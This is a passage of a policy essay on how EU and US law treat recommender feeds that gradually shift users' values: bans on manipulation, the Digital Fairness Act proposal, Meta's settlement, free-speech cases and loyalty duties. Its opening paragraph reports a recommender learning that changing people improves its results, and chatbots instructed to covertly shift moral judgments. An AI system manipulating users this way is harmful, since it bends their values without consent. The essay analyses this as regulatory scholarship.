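Gradual influence falls short on almost every part of the legal test. A recommender may learn by trial and error that changing people improves its results, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, and lawyers could argue at length about whether it did so "purposefully". Ruth also made no single decision that a regulator could point to. If she ends up caring more about running than about her friends, that is not obviously a significant harm, even if she would have objected to the process. The chatbots that Teng and colleagues secretly instructed to change people's moral judgments probably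 used a deceptive technique, but rating one act half a point more leniently would not meet the threshold for significant harm either.

According to the Act's preamble, harms may accumulate over time, so slow damage to someone's health could count. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Both bans could apply to a feed that kept steering a person with an eating disorder towards starvation diets. Lowering the harm threshold to cover every milder case would be a mistake, because ordinary advertising, sermons and political campaigns also try to change what people do without explaining their methods.

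### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a consumer law that would fill part of the gap between these two. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the DSA's ban on dark patterns covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer or privacy law already governs. The proposal would also blacklist designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could extend that list by itself and impose fines of up to 6% of turnover.

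The proposal deals less with ranking. It would let people turn off addictive features that encourage excessive spending, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Two days before publication, Isola expected a control over features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay and infinite scroll. Article 10 bans distortion of "economic behaviour", and the ban's reach may depend largely on how broadly courts read that term. The Commission's existing guidance on consumer law treats continuing to scroll as a commercial decision, so the ban could apply to a feed that tricks Ruth into staying. It would not apply merely because the feed changed her view of a good life.

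Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner, and that some restrictions would protect only minors. The Commission also dropped a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, an option from its own impact assessment. The rules are not yet law, since the European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and they would apply 12 months after the final act enters into force.

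### Meta's settlement with American states

American states obtained changes to Meta's products faster than the EU has. Their case went to trial on 18 August 2026, almost three years after they filed it, and Meta settled in the second week. The states alleged that Meta had built features that drive compulsive use by children, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13.

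The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) summarises the terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift. They can choose a non-personalised feed, and Meta must hide like and reaction counts from them. An independent auditor gets wide access to the company and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

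Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. About $5.3 billion of this depends on Google and TikTok making similar changes and paying similar sums, according to the legal scholar Clay Calvert in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Some reports give a total of $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). The judge has approved the settlement, and its deadlines are in effect (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026).

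Two of the terms affect values as well as time. Hiding like counts removes a number that, on Nguyen's account, can take over what a young person cares about. Because the auditor can speak to the states, the audit is also harder to turn into paperwork than one that goes to the company first. But the settlement does almost nothing for adults, and the terms that California lists don't change what the personalised feed is rewarded for, so a teenager who keeps that feed still gets two hours a day of the same ranking. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the settlement also leaves Meta's underlying data practices unaddressed.

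A settlement does not establish that Meta broke the law or end the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. Those suits can succeed. In March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million, according to Scientific American.

### State laws on feeds, and the limits of free speech

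In 2024, California and New York each passed a law requiring a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor an "addictive feed". Both laws count a feed as addictive if it selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions for things such as accounts the user has asked to follow. Legislators left the subject of the posts out of both laws, partly because the First Amendment protects speech from government interference.

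The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, as a newspaper editor does. A state may not interfere with that expression to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

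The Court left open whether this protection extends to a feed that responds only to how users behave. A company that demotes insults expresses a view about them, but it is less clear what view it expresses when its software shows Ruth whatever she is most likely to stare at. Real feeds mix the two. X's, for example, combines probabilities that reflect users' behaviour with weights that reflect the company's choices about what to promote.

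In September 2025 the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court let most of California's law on addictive feeds stand for the time being, because the challengers had not shown that personalised feeds are generally expressive. It blocked the part that hid like counts from minors by default. In the settlement, Meta has now agreed to hide them. Calvert reports the criticism that some of the settlement's terms would fail under the First Amendment if a statute imposed them, and hiding like counts is a clear example. States can therefore get more by suing than by legislating, but only from one company at a time and without a public vote on the terms.

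Even a duty to assess risks can violate the First Amendment. Another California law required companies to report on the risk that children would see harmful material and to plan how to reduce that risk. In 2024 the same court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies judge speech for the state. American legislators therefore could not simply copy Article 34 of the DSA. A duty to report how often a feed ignores users' instructions would be easier to defend, because nobody would have to decide which posts are harmful.

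Companies that claim their feeds are speech may also expose themselves to liability for what those feeds recommend. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what others post, but not for what the platforms say themselves. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court applied the reasoning in *Moody* to the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a dangerous challenge. It concluded that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so the protection did not cover them. Other courts have disagreed, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

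### A duty of loyalty

Some scholars would base the provider's responsibility on its relationship with the user. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compared online companies with doctors and lawyers, because all of them know a great deal about the people they serve, who can't easily check their work and have to trust them. The law makes doctors and lawyers act in their clients' interests, and Balkin argued that it could impose similar though weaker duties on companies that collect personal data. He thought these duties would be compatible with free speech, because the law already limits what professionals may do with what clients tell them.

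*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, develops a duty that would forbid a company to use data or design its products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. Richards and Hartzog later proposed more specific rules for activities such as personalising a service and influencing its users.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's version in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer than they mean to, whereas a doctor's income does not usually depend on keeping patients ill. The platform's directors also owe duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen concluded that the duty would either be too weak to matter or require a different business model, and that it could distract legislators from breaking up dominant companies.

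The business-model objection to a duty of loyalty is strong, but it also shows that the duty would be most useful as a rule about conflicts of interest. If Ruth pauses posts about running and the company restores them because she still clicks on them, it has used her data against her stated wish for its own gain. A court can see this without knowing how much running is good for her. The company should lose that case even if its terms of service permitted the change.

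A broader duty to serve Ruth's "best interests" has the same problem as Solove's version, because the company would rank her interests for her and a regulator would then decide whether it had ranked them correctly. Loyalty to one user also doesn't protect the farmer whose fields fill with visitors because of her feed. A loyalty law should therefore protect the instructions, limits and aims that people have stated, and leave effects on others to other rules.

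### Could the state end up steering values?

The main objection to all these laws is that a government that can regulate how algorithms influence people's values may use that power to promote its own. China's recommendation rules openly promote the government's values. In a democracy, this could happen more gradually, through a regulator that investigates the feeds whose effects it dislikes. The Commission focused its case against TikTok on sadness and body image, a choice few people would dispute, but the same powers would let it focus on religion or protest.

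In January 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld the law that forced TikTok's sale, relying on the risk to Americans' data. Justice Neil Gorsuch saw a danger in the government's other argument, which was about covert manipulation of content. He remarked that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion", and was glad that the Court had not endorsed the argument.

Companies already influence what people value and answer to fewer people than a government does, so doing nothing would leave the problem in place. The risk depends on the kind of duty the law imposes.

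| Duty | What the state must show | What it can reach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The company failed to measure, record, test or keep its word | Gradual influence, before anyone has proved harm | The company complies only on paper |
| Proven harm | The feed injured people | Serious damage, such as to health | It comes late and misses small effects on many people |
| Content | The feed promoted or buried certain material | Particular posts, quickly | Officials choose what people see |

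Content duties give the state the most direct control over values, so legislators should confine them to material that is already illegal. Duties based on proven harm are safer, because a court has to examine evidence of an injury that people with different values would recognise. But they can miss a lot of harm. Suppose 10% of teenagers would develop a serious body image problem anyway, and a feed raises this to 12%. Among ten million teenage users, the feed causes 200,000 extra cases. Yet each affected teenager has only a one in six chance of being among them, so a court that asks whether the feed more likely than not caused that teenager's problem would reject every claim. A regulator that looks at the whole population could detect the effect.

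Process duties suit gradual influence best, but they aren't neutral either, because someone has to choose what the company measures. Suppose one company's feed raises the importance that people give to religion by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and another's lowers it by 0.2. If officials demand an explanation only from the second company, they are steering what people value. The law should make each company publish and explain its shift. Researchers outside government should draw up the list of subjects to measure, and members of the public chosen by lot should review it. The state should have no power to say which direction is right.

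The law could also require each platform to state how far it will let its feed shift people's views on a few sensitive subjects, and penalize it for exceeding that limit. Letting platforms set their own limits avoids an official one, which would tend to protect whatever most people already believe. A company might set its limits so high that they mean nothing, but they would be public, and users could compare them with a competitor's. The regulator would need to prove only that the company had exceeded its own limit, using results that an auditor could reproduce.
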